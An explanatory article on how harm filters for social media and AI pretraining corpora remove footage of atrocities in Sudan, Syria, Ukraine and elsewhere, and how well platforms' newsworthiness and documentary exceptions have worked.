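# Filtering Violent Material from AI Training Data Without Losing the Historical Record

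## What does harm filtering do, and what value can violent material have?

Harm filtering uses software to remove or flag material that its operators consider harmful, such as graphic violence, hate speech or incitement. Social media platforms filter their users' posts as part of content moderation. AI developers filter pretraining data, the large body of text, images or video from which a model first learns. Some of the material that platforms and developers remove is also a record of history or evidence of a crime.

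Footage from Sudan is a clear example. On 26 October 2025, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, seized El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur. More than 6,000 people died in three days, according to *Rights group accuses three paramilitary commanders of war crimes in Sudan* (Musambi, 2026). RSF fighters filmed many of the killings. One commander, Al-Fateh Abdullah Idris, better known as Abu Lulu, was already notorious for such videos. The Independent describes a clip in which a man pleads to be set free and is executed.

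That clip meets any platform's definition of gore. It is also news, and the New York Times verified it. It belongs to a stream of propaganda as well. Middle East Eye reported that a TikTok account attributed to Abu Lulu had 144,300 followers, and CIR (2025), a research group that works from public online sources, found pro-RSF accounts celebrating his executions soon after the El Fasher videos surfaced. Footage like this also serves as evidence. Amnesty International's *City Under Siege, Children Under Fire* (2026) relies on video, consistent with witness testimony, to identify Abu Lulu as the man executing captives in civilian clothing. According to Mishra's *Sudan* (2026), Nazhat Shameem Khan, deputy prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), told the UN Security Council that the prosecutor's office had concluded from video, audio and satellite evidence that war crimes and crimes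 against humanity took place in the city.

TikTok has since banned the account, an easy decision for a platform, but the case against Abu Lulu is still open. The RSF reportedly arrested him in October 2025 after the videos spread, but Amnesty International (2026), citing Reuters, noted that he had later returned to the fighting. The Associated Press (2025) reported in *ICC prosecutor warns Sudan's paramilitary forces may be committing war crimes* that ICC prosecutors had begun preserving evidence from El Fasher for future trials within about a week of the city's fall. Investigators must now ask TikTok for anything from the account that nobody saved before the ban.

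### Why anyone filters

Even critics of automated removal support taking some material down. In the news release for its report *Video Unavailable*, Human Rights Watch accepts that companies are right to promptly remove material that could incite violence or otherwise harm people, provided their standards respect human rights and due process. Governments also press companies to act quickly. Some material is illegal to host or even to possess, and a developer who copies a large part of the web will copy some of it.

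Developers also filter because models imitate their training data. Training on a lot of gore or abusive text can lead image and language models to produce more of it. Another reason to filter is the harm to people shown in violent footage. Khan described RSF fighters celebrating executions and desecrating the bodies. The dead did not consent to any of this, and each new copy prolongs the humiliation that the men filming intended.

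### Three kinds of value

Evidentiary value is usefulness as proof in an investigation or a court. It depends on the original file and its provenance, the record of where an item came from, who held it and whether anyone altered it. Prosecutors must typically establish that an online item is authentic and show its chain of custody, which Mehandru and Koenig define as information that links everyone who possessed the content and shows how long each had it. The standard guide is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. Its minimum for court is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. Better practice is to also save the video file itself, its metadata (such as the upload time and the uploader's identifier), the surrounding comments, the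 name of the collector and a hash.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Even a slight change to the file produces a different code, so matching codes show that the file is the same one the investigator collected. They don't show where the file came from or whether anyone altered it before then. A clip that was cropped, stripped of its sound and passed through several people before collection can still have a matching hash, despite its very poor provenance. Because any change alters the hash, investigators keep one untouched evidentiary copy and analyze a duplicate.

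A poor copy of a video can still have value as evidence. Amnesty International's analysts located videos by comparing landmarks and terrain with satellite images, and identified fighters by uniform, insignia and dialect. Much of this detail can survive a re-upload, but evidentiary value declines with every step away from the original. The protocol warns that graphic content of high probative value is among the most likely to disappear from the internet.

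Documentary value is usefulness as a record of what happened. It is easier to preserve because any faithful account can provide it, including a copy, a description, a court judgment or a survivor's testimony. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed three videos of RSF fighters executing at least 21 men outside the Sudanese city of El Fula. It published a written account with the speech translated into English, left out the links because the footage was too graphic, and preserved the visual evidence. Readers of that account can learn what happened without watching the killings. A faithful account may need more than the words spoken in a video. CIR found that RSF fighters in El Fasher coerced detainees into saying on camera that they were combatants. A transcript alone would preserve the killers' version, so the account must also describe the coercion.

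The third kind of value is for training systems that detect atrocities. A program can pick out likely executions from thousands of uploads so that a moderator or an investigator can look at those first. To learn to do this, it needs many correctly labelled examples from different wars, in different languages and image qualities. It doesn't need any particular video, and it can learn from a copy as well as from an original. Removing the whole category, however, destroys this value. There is already a sign of this in text, where models become worse at recognising toxicity when their developers filter out toxic pages.

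### How a platform moderates

Platforms usually run an uploaded video through the same sequence of checks, though the details differ. Software first computes the video's hash and compares it with the hashes of files the platform has already banned. Platforms mostly use a more tolerant type of hash than investigators do. It gives similar images similar codes, so a cropped or compressed copy still matches. The check is fast and takes little computing power, but it doesn't account for context. The hash is computed from the images and not the caption, so an execution clip matches whether a news agency or the executioner uploaded it.

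If nothing matches, the video goes to a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely an item is to break a given rule. The classifier gives the video a score, say between 0 and 1, and the platform sets thresholds for acting on it. For illustration, the software might immediately delete a video that scores above 0.95, send one that scores between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave up anything lower unless a user flags it. Human Rights Watch notes that some removals happen so quickly that no user sees the post.

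Human reviewers are the first in this sequence who can properly weigh purpose, and the exceptions in a platform's rules mostly depend on them. A documentary exception is a general rule that exempts material with an educational, documentary, scientific, artistic or journalistic purpose. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also makes newsworthiness allowances, which are case-by-case decisions to leave up material that breaks its rules because the public interest outweighs the harm. A newsworthiness allowance that covers many items at once, such as every use of a certain phrase, is called a scaled allowance.

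The last step is an appeal, which the uploader can make only if they are alive, free and still have an account. Investigators are in a weaker position. National police can often use a warrant or court order to make a company hand over deleted content, but international investigators have no such powers. If software deletes a video before anyone watches it, nobody outside the company knows about it.

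### How a training corpus is made

A developer building a training corpus, the finished collection of pretraining data, starts with far more material than people could review. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) estimate that Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, holds around 250 billion web pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion each month. A person reading one page a minute, day and night, would need about 475,000 years to read the existing pages. A simple language classifier can process a thousand documents a second on one processor core.

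So the developer passes the pages through a series of automatic filters. The table lists these filters in a common order, though the order varies between corpora, and shows how they can remove a page about an atrocity. C4, the example in two rows, is an English web corpus that Google researchers released in 2020.

| Step | What happens | How violent material can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Software follows links and saves pages | A platform or publisher has already taken the page down |
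| Extraction | Software strips out web code and menus; C4's rules also drop lines with no closing punctuation or fewer than four words | A list of the dead loses every line |
| Language filter | A classifier guesses the language; C4 kept only pages that scored at least 0.99 for English | Testimony in Arabic never enters an English corpus |
| Blocklist | Software removes pages that come from listed sites or contain listed words | A judgment in a sexual violence case contains a listed word |
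| Quality filter | A classifier favours pages that resemble a chosen set of good texts, such as Wikipedia and books | A survivor's unpolished post scores low |
| Harm filter | A classifier scores each page for toxicity, and pages above a threshold go | Quoted slurs and descriptions of killing raise the score of a report that condemns them |
| Deduplication | Software removes copies and near-copies | Repeated accounts shrink to one |
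| Training | The model learns from what is left, with more weight on some sources than others | A source with little weight has little influence |

Only the harm filter and the blocklist are meant to catch harmful content. The other steps don't screen for violence, but they can still remove pages about it from the training data, and an audit of the harm filter alone would not find those removals.

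Albalak and colleagues describe all these filters with one scheme. A utility function v assigns each document x a number v(x), and a selection rule uses that number to decide whether to keep the document, typically by checking whether it is above a threshold. For a blocklist, v(x) is 1 if the page contains none of the listed words and 0 if it contains any. C4's blocklist covered whole pages, so a single listed word removed the entire page. Later corpus builders avoided that list because it tended to strip out legal and medical text. A quality filter is less strict when it includes some randomness. The one used for OpenAI's GPT-3 compared each page's score with a random draw, so some low-scoring pages got through.

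Developers usually start with the filters that need the least computing, then run the more demanding ones on whatever remains. This order saves a great deal of computing, but a word match can remove a tribunal's judgment before it reaches a classifier able to recognise it as a judgment.

Of these steps, deduplication does the least harm to the historical record. One common method breaks each document into overlapping runs of words and compares the sets. For DeepMind's MassiveText corpus, software treated two documents as duplicates when the runs they shared made up at least 80 percent of all the distinct runs in the pair, and deleted one at random. The remaining copy may lack a date or source that the deleted one had. That would matter to a court, but the remaining copy can still have documentary value.

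Training data filtering has no equivalent to a platform's appeal process. Writers get no notice when a filter removes their pages from a corpus, and few developers publish enough about their harm filters for outsiders to work out what was removed.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of flagged items that the filter was right to flag. Recall is the share of items the filter should have flagged that it did flag.

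Suppose a developer has 100 web pages. Ten promote violence. Researchers call text toxic if it promotes or enacts a harm, so these ten pages are toxic. Another 20 are topical, meaning they discuss violence without promoting it, as a history of a massacre or a witness statement does. The other 70 are unrelated to violence, such as recipes and football results. The developer wants to remove only the ten toxic pages. A filter flags 12 pages, eight toxic and four topical.

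Precision = 8 / 12 = 67 percent

Recall = 8 / 10 = 80 percent

The filter classified 94 of the 100 pages correctly, but its four false alarms were all topical pages, so it removed a fifth of the historical material. The developer can't see this loss from precision or recall. They have to count the errors on topical pages separately, which requires someone to have labelled those pages as topical first.

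Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold for removal to catch the two toxic pages that slipped through. The filter flags 20 pages, including all ten toxic ones, so recall rises to 100 percent. Precision falls to 50 percent, and the filter removes half of the pages that record violence.

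## What evidence of atrocities has automated moderation removed?

The largest documented losses come from Syria, where YouTube's software took down hundreds of thousands of war videos in the summer of 2017. Later cases in Ukraine, Iran and the Palestinian territories are smaller or harder to count. Platforms have also removed footage because of user complaints, government requests and sanctions law, and a more accurate classifier would not have prevented those removals.

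### What such footage can prove

On 15 August 2017, the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander suspected of the war crime of murder over his alleged role in 33 killings in and around Benghazi. According to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020), the warrant rested largely on seven videos of the killings, some of which al-Werfalli's own unit had posted. This was the first time such videos had played a key part in starting an ICC investigation into a particular series of crimes.

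In *YouTube Removals Threaten Evidence and the People that Provide it*, Edwards describes three of the clips. An 18-second clip from March 2017 shows a gunman executing three bound people facing a wall. In a second, posted that June, the same man apparently supervises the killing of four kneeling captives. He also appears in a third, in which 20 captives die. Together, the clips link one man to repeated executions and suggest that he was in charge.

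YouTube quickly removed the June video. The case survived because ICC investigators were following the killings as they happened and could save what they found. That is unusual for the court, which often begins work years after a crime. Al-Werfalli never stood trial because gunmen killed him in Benghazi in March 2021.

Footage can be just as important when it shows no crime. In 2017, a Swedish court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, to life in prison for taking part in the execution of captured soldiers in 2012. A video showed him at the killing, but he claimed that the prisoners had been through a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, found YouTube videos of the battle that preceded the execution and got their exact posting times from the company. Facebook supplied data from the militia's deleted account, including a time-stamped announcement of the attack. According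 to The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017), this evidence showed that the execution took place no more than 48 hours after the announcement, which disproved the claim of a long trial.

### Syria before and after the 2017 classifier

Syrian footage was already disappearing before YouTube introduced its new software. In January 2014, a photographer named Abdulsalam took pictures of a bakery in al-Bab after a barrel bomb hit it, and posted them on Facebook within hours, partly to keep them safe. Seven months later, Facebook removed them because users had complained about the gore. His own copies had burned earlier, when Islamic State stormed the town. A researcher investigating attacks on bakeries told The Intercept that such pictures could become important evidence at a trial.

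In June 2017, YouTube began using machine learning to search for violent and extremist videos. The Syrian Archive, a group founded in 2014 to preserve footage of the Syrian war, reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that some 180 channels had closed since the change. Its co-founder, Hadi al-Khatib, told The New Arab in September that the archive had worked with YouTube to restore about 20 channels containing some 400,000 videos. YouTube was still deciding whether to restore another 150,000.

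Wrongly removing a channel could take down far more videos than wrongly removing a single clip, because the restored channels held an average of 20,000 videos each. The Intercept reported a much higher count of 900 groups shut down almost overnight, but it probably mistook the number the archive had reviewed for the number shut down.

The closures affected groups that analysed the war as well as people who filmed it. Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts from public online sources, lost a channel, and Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths from airstrikes, lost videos. The Idlib Media Center, one of the few outlets filming in the last province under rebel control, lost three years of work. It recovered some of its videos only after asking the Syrian Archive for help. Al-Khatib said YouTube sometimes restored a channel the archive had vouched for, then deleted it again a few days later.

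Outlets without such contacts had fewer options. A manager at Qasioun News Agency, which had 80 correspondents across Syria, said YouTube had removed nearly 6,000 of its videos since 2014 and restored only some. He repeatedly wrote to YouTube through the help button on his account and got no reply. His count starts three years before the new classifier, so the classifier can't have removed all of those videos.

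By mid-2020, Mnemonic, the Syrian Archive's parent organisation, had supported successful requests to restore 650,357 items. It considered this a fraction of what the platforms had deleted, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

### Less human review in 2020

Until March 2020, YouTube said a person checked every video its software flagged as extremist before the company removed it. On 16 March it announced that, because of the pandemic, automated systems would start removing some content without human review.

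YouTube removed 6.1 million videos between January and March. Software had flagged 93.4 percent of them, and about half of those were removed before any user watched them. Most had nothing to do with war. About 11 percent, or 700,000 videos, broke the rules on violent or graphic content, and 4 percent promoted violence or extremism. Since only the last two weeks of the quarter followed the announcement, these figures can't show how many more mistakes YouTube made with fewer reviewers.

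Facebook's figures for the same quarter show only some of its errors. It removed 25.5 million pieces of graphic violence, and users appealed fewer than 2 percent of the removals. Facebook restored one in four of the items they appealed. The error rate was probably lower among removals that nobody appealed, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but nobody outside the company can check. Appeals also miss many mistakes. Among posts that Facebook had removed as terrorist propaganda, it restored 22,900 after an appeal and 199,200 without one.

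### Counting dead links

Organizations outside the platforms can estimate losses by checking whether material they have already cited or copied is still online. In April 2020, Human Rights Watch checked the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube links in its public reports going back to 2007. Mnemonic compared its Syrian and Yemeni collections with what remained online that June.

| Collection | Items checked | No longer available | Share |
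|---|---|---|---|
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These numbers overstate what platforms removed, because users also delete their own posts or make them private, and error messages rarely give the reason. In 2015, for example, the US-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video of an airstrike near Mosul with a caption saying that the target was a car-bomb factory. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi who watched it, recognised his own home and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. The coalition took the video down in November 2016, after a journalist asked about it. In a count of dead links, that video would look the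 same as one a classifier had deleted.

The numbers also leave out the many videos that were removed before anyone cited or saved them. Mnemonic still has copies of everything in its part of the table. Human Rights Watch had no comprehensive archive of the material it linked to, and asked the three companies for access to the missing items without success.

### Ukraine in 2022 and 2023

YouTube removed more than 15,000 videos related to Ukraine in ten days of March 2022. The digital rights group EFF cites this figure in an article about the loss of war crimes evidence, but TheWrap's *YouTube to Remove Videos ‘Denying, Minimizing or Trivializing’ Ukraine Invasion* reported that it counts videos that broke rules on hate speech, misinformation and graphic content. The total later passed 70,000, and Irish Examiner's *YouTube removes more than 9,000 channels and 70,000 videos* says these included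 videos calling the invasion a "liberation mission". Some of the graphic videos may have documented attacks, but YouTube's totals don't separate them from propaganda.

Facebook made a mistake in April 2022 when it temporarily blocked hashtags that people were using to document the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. Meta blamed its automatic scanning for violent content.

For the BBC's report *AI* (2023), journalists tested Instagram and YouTube with four videos by Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist. He had filmed the bodies of at least 17 civilians in a Kyiv suburb. Russian troops had shot the civilians as they tried to flee. Facebook and Instagram had already removed the footage when Zakharenko posted it himself. The BBC uploaded the videos to Instagram from dummy accounts, and Instagram removed three of them within a minute. YouTube restricted the same three to adults,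 then removed them ten minutes later. When the journalists tried again, the videos wouldn't upload. They appealed, arguing that the footage contained evidence of war crimes, but the appeal failed.

The speed of the removals strongly suggests that software made the decisions, and the failed second upload is consistent with a hash match. But the test was small and used dummy accounts with no reputation. A platform may treat a new account that posts gore more harshly than an established newsroom. The test therefore shows what an unknown witness might face, but doesn't measure how often platforms wrongly remove war footage overall.

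### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In early October 2025, YouTube deleted the channels of Al-Haq, the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights and Al Mezan, three groups that document abuses against Palestinians. The channels held more than 700 videos. These included a documentary about mothers in Gaza and an investigation into the killing of a Palestinian American journalist, according to *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations* (Mazurov and Valdez, 2025).

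YouTube said it deleted the videos as a direct result of US sanctions. A month earlier, the State Department had sanctioned the groups for helping the ICC to investigate Israelis, and US law largely forbids Americans from dealing with sanctioned organisations. American nonprofits argued that the law didn't require YouTube to delete the videos. Front Line Defenders' *OPT/Israel* (2026) points out that fear of penalties can lead companies to cut ties even where the law allows them to continue.

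The sanctions were still in force in October 2026. On 23 November, a federal judge ruled that the US government may not punish Americans for sharing evidence of Israeli war crimes with the ICC, or information with the three groups. Earlier rulings had covered only the people who sued. This one protects all Americans (Hurowitz, 2026, *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory*). It restrains the government but doesn't order YouTube to restore anything.

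Governments also ask platforms to take down particular posts. In 2021, Human Rights Watch criticised Facebook for often removing content at governments' request and singled out Israel's Cyber Unit, which flags posts to social media companies (Common Dreams, 2021). *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026) cites company records showing that Israel urged Meta to remove posts supporting Iran. Such posts are mostly political speech, but governments can use the same channel to request the removal of footage of an attack.

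The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) describes a study of 3,520 cases on Facebook and Instagram. The cases include suspended accounts and posts that Meta made harder to find, as well as restricted content, so the total is a poor measure of how much evidence disappeared.

The removal of two Instagram videos from Iran is better documented. Iranian authorities violently suppressed protests in January 2026 and cut off internet access. The following month, one user posted footage of dead and badly injured people in a Tehran hospital, and another posted similar footage from morgues in Mashhad, partly to help families find their relatives' bodies. Meta removed both videos, and the users appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* records that once it raised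 the cases, Meta admitted that its rules allowed both videos and restored them for adults, behind a warning screen. The errors can't be attributed to a classifier without knowing whether software or a reviewer made the original decisions.

For Sudan, the clearest known removal is TikTok's ban on the account attributed to Abu Lulu. Mnemonic and a partner have run a Sudanese Archive since 2019, but there appears to be no public count of removals from the current war comparable to the Syrian one.

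### Why platforms remove the wrong footage

Moderation is difficult mainly because the same video can serve opposite purposes. A fighter may post a video of an execution to frighten people, and a witness may repost it to expose him. The two posts differ only in their caption, account and audience. Hash matching uses none of these, so banning every copy removes the witness's post along with the fighter's. Reading the caption doesn't always solve the problem, because captions can mislead, as the one on the Mosul airstrike video did.

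Kayyali (2022), in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, writes that YouTube's 2017 system wrongly removed content because of where it came from or because it was in Arabic. If moderators label most Arabic war footage as extremist, a classifier trained on those labels may learn to treat Arabic itself as a sign of extremism.

Shared hash lists can spread one company's error to many others. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to build a common database of hashes for terrorist content, which they run through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). By July 2020 it held more than 300,000 hashes. A member that judges a video to be terrorist content can add its hash, and other companies can use the hash to block the video at upload. Each company may decide for itself what to do with a match, but Human Rights Watch expects that small ones will remove matches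 automatically because they can't afford to review them. Outsiders can't inspect the list, so they can't tell how many records of atrocities are on it.

Legal deadlines make wrongful removal more likely, because a company that misses one risks a penalty, while deleting a witness's video mostly harms other people. In September 2017, Britain's prime minister, Theresa May, called on companies to remove extremist content within two hours. An EU regulation that has applied since June 2022 gives them one hour to obey an official removal order.

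A simple calculation shows the effect. Let p be the probability that a flagged video really is illegal propaganda, M the cost to the company of leaving propaganda up and W the cost to the company of deleting a legitimate video. Deleting is the cheaper choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as:

p > W / (W + M)

If deleting a legitimate video costs the company as much as leaving propaganda up, it should delete only videos that are more likely than not to be propaganda. If leaving propaganda up costs nine times as much, the threshold drops from 50 percent to 10 percent, and the company saves money by deleting a video that has an 85 percent chance of being legitimate. A short deadline makes this worse because reviewers have less time to find out what the video is.

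Mistakes are also hard to correct, because it is up to the uploader to appeal. Edwards notes that civilians under siege and journalists facing death threats may put themselves in more danger by challenging a removal. When an Amnesty analyst asked YouTube to restore a video that reportedly showed an extrajudicial killing in Nigeria, the company said it couldn't. A spokesperson explained that in such cases YouTube has to respect the wishes of the person who posted the video.

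### What the counts cannot show

Nobody knows how much evidence platforms have removed. Companies publish removal totals by which rule a post broke, not by whether it could be useful in court. The BBC's *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?* reported that TikTok removed 80 million videos for all reasons in three months, 94.2 percent of them before anyone had watched them. A European war crimes investigator told Human Rights Watch that a post people have seen almost always leaves a trace, because others mention it online, and he can then ask the company for it; a video blocked at upload leaves no such trace.

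It is also unclear how many removed videos survive elsewhere. In July 2019, Nick Waters, an investigator at Bellingcat, found a high-definition video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen that had killed at least 55 civilians. The video was much clearer than any he had seen before and had been on YouTube for years, but it was gone the next day. YouTube wouldn't supply a copy, but Waters learned in 2020 that Mnemonic had saved one. Bellingcat had a similar problem with its work on Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. When lawyers asked for its findings, much of the source material had gone offline, and its staff had to spend significant time finding other copies.

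The effect on prosecutions is harder still to measure. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten convictions in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden in cases that involved photos or videos from social media. There is no list of cases that failed because a video had disappeared, and one would be difficult to compile because investigators can't report a video missing if they never knew it existed. Some of the harm falls outside criminal trials. Imad, a pharmacist from Aleppo, needed to prove for his asylum application that he was at the scene of a 2013 bombing. He was sure that television crews had filmed his pharmacy, but when he looked for the footage online, he found a deleted video.

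### How the platforms respond

YouTube admitted in 2017 that it had handled the rollout of its new system badly and should have kept human rights groups better informed. Its public policy director, Juniper Downs, said that both people and machines make mistakes and that the company used them to retrain its staff and software. Downs also defended the need to judge context, since one user may post a clip as news and another may post the same clip to celebrate violence. Attorps, the Swedish prosecutor, told The Intercept that the removals worried him as a prosecutor but that he was a bit relieved as a citizen.

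In 2020, Twitter told Human Rights Watch that current technology wasn't accurate enough to automate these decisions fully. It said it used content-analysis software to help choose what staff should review, but not as the sole basis for removing accounts.

By 2023, YouTube was stressing that it was not an archive and that people who document abuses should secure their own copies. This is sound advice, but not everyone can follow it. Abdulsalam's copies burned, and Syrian journalists told the BBC that bombing had destroyed their originals. Technology executives had also encouraged people to rely on online services. In 2013, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, wrote that anyone with a phone and internet access would be able to help hold the powerful to account.

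Meta said it answers valid legal requests from law enforcement and was exploring other ways to support international investigations. Both companies also said they make exceptions for graphic war footage in the public interest and can limit it to adults, but neither made an exception for the three videos in the BBC's test.

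## How have exceptions for newsworthy and documentary material performed?

Most rules against violent footage include an exception for material in the public interest. Footage from Syria and Ukraine was removed despite such exceptions, so an exception's wording doesn't reliably predict how well it works.

Whether an exception is workable depends on scale, speed, consistency and access. The platform must be able to apply it to the millions of items it removes, not only the few that senior staff see. The exception must take effect while the footage still matters, which can mean within hours when families are searching for missing people. Two reviewers looking at the same post should usually reach the same decision. A witness with a phone and 50 followers should benefit as much as a government minister or a newsroom.

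These tests can conflict. Software can apply a simple rule to every post within seconds, but the rule doesn't account for why someone posted the footage, and judging that takes people and time.

### Meta's newsworthiness allowance

Facebook created its allowance for newsworthy content after removing one of the best-known photographs of the Vietnam War. Nick Ut's 1972 picture shows nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked from a napalm attack, and Facebook treated it as child nudity. It also removed the photo from the page of Norway's prime minister, who had posted it in protest. Facebook backed down after an international outcry and introduced the allowance in October 2016, according to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*.

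Only specialist staff at Meta can grant a newsworthiness allowance, so someone must first escalate the post past the ordinary reviewers to teams with more time and expertise. The content policy team then weighs the public interest in keeping the post visible against the risk of harm. It considers whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public safety or expresses a view under political debate. It also considers the country's political system, whether the country is at war or holding an election, and whether its press is free. Meta removes any post that poses too great a risk of physical, emotional or financial harm, however newsworthy it is.

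Meta has published four yearly counts:

| Year to 1 June | Allowances | For politicians | Politicians' share | Scaled allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | 19% | Not reported |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 13% | 17 |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 44% | 6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 45% | 6 |

Meta usually adds a new count in August, but by 23 September 2026 it had added none for the year to June 2026. Its later notice, *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026), has no figure either.

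Meta's newsworthiness allowances for people who aren't politicians fell from 60 in the year to June 2023 to 18 the year after, then rose to 24. Politicians now receive nearly half of all allowances, although Meta doesn't presume that their words are newsworthy and anyone's post can qualify.

The table counts decisions, and a single scaled allowance might protect thousands of posts, but Meta doesn't publish how many. The totals also include allowances unrelated to violence, such as one that let a Brazilian politician post a film clip showing bare nipples in a complaint about cinema funding.

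The best figure for violent footage alone comes from the Oversight Board's *Sudan graphic video* decision. Meta told the board that it had documented 17 allowances for graphic violence in the year to 8 March 2022. Under the same policy, it had removed 90.7 million items in the first nine months of 2021. Most of those removals were probably right, and much war footage needs no allowance because Meta's ordinary rules let adults see many violent deaths behind a warning screen. But if one in 10,000 removed items was a record of abuse that deserved an allowance, Meta should have granted about 9,000 in those nine months. The board thought it unlikely that only 17 items had qualified.

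Meta couldn't send every item to a specialist. It was removing about 332,000 violent items a day, and at ten minutes each, checking them all would take some 6,900 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking one item in 100 would take about 70 people, which a company of Meta's size could afford. Picking the right items is the hard part, and it falls to the same software and front-line reviewers who are making the mistakes.

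### The Armenian prisoner-of-war video

The allowance worked fairly well for a video from the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which the Oversight Board describes in *Armenian prisoners of war video* (2023). In October 2022, a Facebook page that documents alleged Azerbaijani war crimes posted footage of soldiers pulling captives from rubble. Black squares hide the soldiers' faces, but the Armenian captives' faces are visible. Some captives are injured and others appear to be dead. Someone off camera shouts abuse at a wounded man.

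Meta bans images that identify prisoners of war, even when the user condemns their treatment. The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners from insults and public curiosity. People who recognise a prisoner may also later shun or attack him or his family. One post clearly broke Meta's rule, so it needed an allowance to stay up.

The page had fewer than 1,000 followers. The video had fewer than 100 views, and nobody had shared or reported it. Meta's security team found it only because the team was monitoring the conflict and had seen the same footage on Twitter. The team sent it for review, and policy staff granted an allowance within two days of the original post. They had no evidence that such videos were making life worse for prisoners in this conflict, but they did have evidence that international organisations were using them to press Azerbaijan to stop the mistreatment. Meta referred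 the case to the board, which agreed with the decision.

Even here, technical and human errors kept Meta from automatically putting a warning screen on every copy of the video. Meta had added the video to a matching bank, a store of known files meant to trigger the screens, but staff had to finish adding them by hand about a month later.

The ban on identifying prisoners is also enforced differently from the ban on gore. Front-line reviewers can't enforce it alone, because they would need to know who the captives are and who is holding them. They must escalate a post before anyone removes it, so specialists can consider an allowance while the post is still online. With gore, software or a front-line reviewer removes the post, and specialists see it only if somebody objects or an internal team steps in.

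The board asked for clearer guidance on such cases. In *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023), Meta promised to publish the case as an example, which it has since done, but agreed only to consider giving its reviewers more specific instructions.

### The general exception that Meta declined to adopt

The Sudanese case went much worse. On 26 October 2021, the day after a military coup, a Facebook user posted a video of a person lying beside a car with a severe head wound and a detached eye. The caption urged people not to trust the military. Meta's software flagged the video, a moderator removed it the same day, and the company barred the user from posting for 30 days. After the user appealed, Meta granted an allowance on 29 October, but it didn't restore the video until 2 December because of an internal miscommunication.

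The Oversight Board found a contradiction in Meta's policy. In the policy's introduction, Meta promised to allow graphic content that raised awareness of human rights abuses, but the rule itself banned every video of dismemberment outside a medical setting. The board recommended an exception that would leave such videos up, behind a warning screen, when users shared them to document abuses or raise awareness of them.

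Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Graphic Video* that a general exception would be difficult to apply at its scale, because these decisions require a careful balance between privacy, safety and free expression. It agreed to study the idea. According to Meta's update for the last quarter of 2023, quoted in the Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026), the company chose to keep removing such videos by default and to consider allowing them on escalation, when staff have more context.

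Meta reasonably worries that if a general exception let a few words of condemnation keep a video up, people who enjoy gore would soon learn to write them. But scale is a bigger problem for escalation, because an allowance depends on a small team that sees only a few cases, while thousands of reviewers can apply a general rule, even if they make mistakes.

The Oversight Board raised the same objection in *India sexual harassment video* (2022), a case about a video of men sexually assaulting a woman in India. An Instagram account for the perspectives of Dalits, who were once called "untouchables", had posted the video. The board agreed with Meta's decision to restore the post but found the newsworthiness allowance inadequate for handling such cases at scale. It also called the allowance vague and too dependent on discretion, with no clear criteria for assessing harm, according to Newslaundry's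 *‘Public interest’: Meta panel upholds move to restore Insta video* (2022).

The Oversight Board doesn't want general exceptions everywhere. It accepted case-by-case review for prisoners of war because a wrong decision could put them in serious danger. It also overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video of a captive of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, and told Meta to set up a specialised team to find posts that expose prisoners of war during a conflict.

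### Board decisions on other conflicts

In June 2022, an Instagram user posted a video of bloodied bodies after an attack on a Nigerian church. Meta removed it. In *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023), the Oversight Board ordered Meta to restore the video behind a warning screen. The board thought this would protect the victims' privacy and still let people discuss events that some governments may want to suppress.

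The Oversight Board (2024) found that Meta's software had wrongly removed a video from Gaza showing the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital, with a caption condemning the attack. The user had appealed to Meta, but software rejected the appeal because classifiers rated the video as very likely to break the rules, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. The appeal did little to catch the error because it relied on the same kind of judgment that had removed the video.

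After the board took up the Al-Shifa case, Meta said it wasn't sure whether the video showed internal organs. It said that even if it did, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. This position is hard to reconcile with Meta's policy of removing such videos by default.

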